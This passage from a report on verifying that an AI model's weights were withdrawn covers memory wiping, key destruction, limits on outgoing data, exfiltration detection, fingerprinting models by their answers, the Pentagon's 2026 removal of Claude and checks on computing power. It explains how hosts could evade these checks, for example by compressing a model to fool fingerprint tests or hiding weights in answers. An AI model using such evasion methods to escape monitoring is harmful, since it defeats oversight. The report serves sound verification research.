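Amodo Design estimates from the speeds it measured that wiping the working memory of one unit of Nvidia's GB200 system would take about 43 minutes. Wiping the drives as well would raise that to more than 24 hours. The test drive was supposed to write 4,000 megabytes a second, but it slowed sharply after the first 12 gigabytes and took about an hour and 35 minutes to fill one terabyte. An owner in a hurry might prefer to remove the drives and shred them in front of inspectors.

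The owner must also wipe all the connected machines at once, since the model could otherwise move from one to another before the test. Cankaya says the verifier must rule out help from neighbouring machines, by timing or by disconnecting them. He knows of no demonstration that timing over a network can distinguish one server's memory from another's, so unplugging the cables is safer for now. Network switches also have memory, and flash drives may have spare capacity that nobody can erase.

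Each machine has to reserve a small part of its memory for the software that runs the test. Amodo Design expects to get this part below about one gigabyte, which is far too little to hold the model. But a thousand machines would have up to a terabyte of reserved memory between them, enough in principle to store the whole model in pieces, so the verifier would have to check that memory as well.

A successful wipe supports the claim that the tested machines held none of their old data when the test ended. It doesn't show whether someone carried out a drive containing the model the day before, or whether the tested machines ever held the model.

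### Destroying the key

Encryption lets inspectors account for a key of a few dozen bytes instead of a terabyte of weights. The owner stores the weights in the host state only in encrypted form and keeps the key abroad. A server there releases the key to a chip only after attestation that the chip is running the approved software. The chip then decrypts the weights inside protected memory. Nvidia sells a version of this protection as Confidential Computing, and Baker and colleagues note that some such security features are already common.

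To withdraw the model, the owner stops releasing the key, switches off the chips and destroys the key. Every encrypted copy then becomes useless, including any the host made secretly. This is a great advantage over erasure, which works only on machines the verifier knows about.

But a key is even easier to copy than a model, and nobody can prove that no spare exists. How much this matters depends on whom the verifier distrusts. An owner that wants to keep its model away from the host has no reason to leave a key behind. If the verifier suspects the owner and the host of working together, it could insist on splitting the key at the start, so that the chips need one part from the owner and one from the verifier. The verifier can then destroy its part and be sure that it is gone. The owner may object, since the verifier could shut down the model at any time.

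The more serious weakness is that the chips have to decrypt the weights to use them. As with attestation of location, a host with physical control of the chips may be able to break their protections and copy the decrypted weights. Destroying the key would not affect that copy. It therefore supports only the claim that the encrypted copies can't be used, as long as no spare key exists.

The two methods work well together. If the drives held only encrypted weights, the owner would need to wipe only the working memory, which takes minutes instead of a day. The verifier would still need evidence that nobody had ever written decrypted weights to a drive.

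### Whether a copy left earlier

A perfect wipe on the last day would not help if someone had sent the model elsewhere months before. The simplest protection is to limit how much data can leave the data centre. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026), a study of compressing AI-written text, notes that an attacker can't steal more than 10 gigabytes of anything if only 10 gigabytes leave.

The limit has to account for smaller versions of the model. One gigabyte a day adds up to 730 gigabytes in two years, which is less than the full terabyte but more than the 500 gigabytes the same model takes up at four bits per parameter.

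Strict limits on outgoing data are hard to combine with a busy service, which must send answers to its customers. The same study notes that text compresses much better than weights, so the owner could compress the answers and set a lower limit. It also suggests that the most capable models could answer only very short questions from a weaker model, which would write the full text for users.

Someone who controls the server could also hide pieces of the model in ordinary answers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) presents a check for this. A language model chooses each token, a word or part of a word, partly at random, using numbers generated from a seed. A trusted server repeats the calculation with the same question and seed, and flags tokens that the model was unlikely to have chosen. In tests on a 30-billion-parameter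 model, this reduced the information an attacker could hide to less than 0.5% of the traffic, with a false alarm rate below 1%. For a one-terabyte model on a service that sends out a terabyte a day, the paper estimates that the theft would take more than 200 days instead of about one. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) likewise concludes that such checks can slow these leaks but can't stop them, because a service has to send out answers.

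The verifier also needs records that the operator can't rewrite. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes a way to collect evidence of a cluster's data traffic that its operator can't tamper with, but it doesn't cover undeclared computers. Such records and a low limit together support the claim that no full copy left through the monitored connections after monitoring began. They don't rule out copies that a technician carried out on a drive, or copies made while the weights were on their way into the host state.

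### Recognising a model by its answers

If a copy survived, someone might use it to run a service. The verifier could try to recognise the model by sending the same questions to the suspect service and to a reference copy supplied by the owner, then comparing the answers.

The verifier can't expect identical answers, even from the same model with the same seed, because small rounding differences between computers sometimes change a token. When Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues reran honest answers from four models, 0.4% to 1.75% of tokens differed, and 41% to 87% of the answers contained at least one difference.

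Statistical tests can allow for this. Rinberg and colleagues describe two that need nothing from a service except its answers. One compares a sample of those answers with a sample from a trusted copy of the model. The other checks whether the service's answers rank among the reference model's as they would if the same model had produced both. A related method, which needs the seed, can distinguish a model from a version compressed to four bits per parameter. Within 300 tokens, it scored above 0.999 on a scale where 1 is perfect separation and 0.5 is guessing.

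Researchers designed these tests for customers who want to know whether a company is running the model it advertises. The company wants its answers to match the advertised model's, so any difference counts against it. But after a withdrawal, a host that has kept the model wants its answers to look different. It can fool a test sensitive enough to detect four-bit compression just by compressing the model. It could also retrain the model slightly or add hidden instructions that change its style.

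A close match would still be strong evidence that the host had kept the model, but a mismatch would be only weak evidence that the model was gone. If a host that had kept the model had a 90% chance of disguising it, a mismatch would lower the verifier's suspicion as little as the satellite search that failed to find the 1,000 missing chips did.

The host could also distill the old model, which means training a new model on its answers. The new model would have different weights but some of the same abilities, so even a perfect test for the original file would miss it. The parties would have to decide in advance whether the agreement covered such a model. If the host uses the withdrawn model only in private, for instance inside a military network, the verifier has no answers to test.

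### The Pentagon removes Claude

In 2026 the US Department of Defense set out to remove Anthropic's model Claude from its own systems. The department had used Claude for classified work, but Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a ban with a six-month deadline. This should have been much easier than a contested withdrawal between states, because the department was both host and verifier and wanted the model gone.

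A Pentagon memo of 6 March gave commanders 180 days to remove Anthropic's products, including from systems for nuclear weapons and missile defence, according to CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*. The Pentagon's chief information officer could grant exemptions for critical work that had no alternative. A second memo in April restarted the 180-day period, moving the deadline to 29 September, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026).

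Contractors had to report their own use of Anthropic's products through an online form and certify that they had complied. Reporting was difficult even for honest companies, because software firms build on one another's products and a user may not know that a program relies on Claude. Franklin Turner, a government contracts lawyer quoted in Financial Express' *Anthropic can still be used by Trump's Pentagon* (2026), said most vendors would find it "really hard" to certify removal from their entire supply chain. The department had the same difficulty as the IAEA and the OPCW in establishing that declarations were complete, although it was dealing with its own suppliers.

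Anthropic could do little to check the removal itself. It told a federal appeals court that it had no visibility into its models and no "kill switch" once the Pentagon had deployed them, according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026). In an earlier hearing, the government did not dispute that Anthropic could not alter Claude on government systems, but said an audit was under way, S&P Global reported. That audit concerned Anthropic's ability to interfere with the model, not whether the department had removed it.

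Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that, as of 11 September, Defense Department officials expected to have all classified work off Anthropic's models by October. In October the department announced that it "has ceased the use of Anthropic products", according to MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*. The BBC had asked about this after several people said that Claude was still in wide use. They said the department had been using it only a week earlier, including in operations against Iran, according to the BBC's report, which MyJoyOnline republished as *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*. Claude was hard to remove quickly because it was part of Maven, the Pentagon's main platform for organising intelligence.

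Both accounts may be true, since the last users could have stopped within that week. But the publicly reported checks were forms and certificates that the users filled in themselves. The announcement concerned only use, and a department can stop using a model while keeping its weights on a server or in a backup. The most specific public evidence about continued use came from people who worked with the system, which supports Baker and colleagues' view that insiders are a valuable source for verification.

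### Checking the computing power instead

Since files are hard to find, the verifier could check the chips needed to run them. This doesn't help much in ruling out a single copy. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 16 of them, in two ordinary servers, can hold a one-terabyte model with memory left over. MIRI's draft treaty would let anyone keep that many chips outside monitored sites. The 1,000 chips unaccounted for in the earlier example could run about 60 copies.

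Computing power does limit how much a host can do with the model. Producing one token takes about two operations per parameter, or 2 × 10¹² for a trillion parameters. At 8-bit precision and 40% utilisation, 16 chips could produce roughly:

16 × 2 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 / (2 × 10¹²) = 6,400 tokens a second

That would serve about 130 users at 50 tokens a second each. The full 20,000 chips could serve about 160,000. Removing nearly all the chips would therefore prevent the host from offering the model to its whole population or running a huge number of copies as automated workers, but a small team could still use it.

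If some chips stay in the host state for permitted work, the verifier has to know what they are being used for. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) examines whether demanding calculations can show how busy a chip is, without relying on the chip's built-in security. This could reveal that supposedly idle chips are in use, but it would not identify the model they are running.

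Scher and Thiergart describe a fuller method, in which the operator keeps a register of everything its chips have done and the verifier reruns a sample. The operator then has to show that too little chip time is left over for a violation. This method also makes tests of a model's answers more useful. The operator supplies the seeds and claims that a particular permitted model produced the answers, so any differences again count against the operator. Between jobs, the verifier could have the operator fill the spare memory with random data, leaving no room for the withdrawn model. Cankaya lists, as an unsolved problem, a version of this that allows mostly normal operation.

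Checking computing power is the better approach when the concern is large-scale use, and the only one available when the host already has its own copy. It is a poor safeguard against a model that could do serious harm while running on two servers, for example by finding flaws in software that other countries depend on. For such a model, the owner would have to encrypt the weights and limit outgoing data before the first copy entered the host state, because neither measure can recover a copy that has already leaked.
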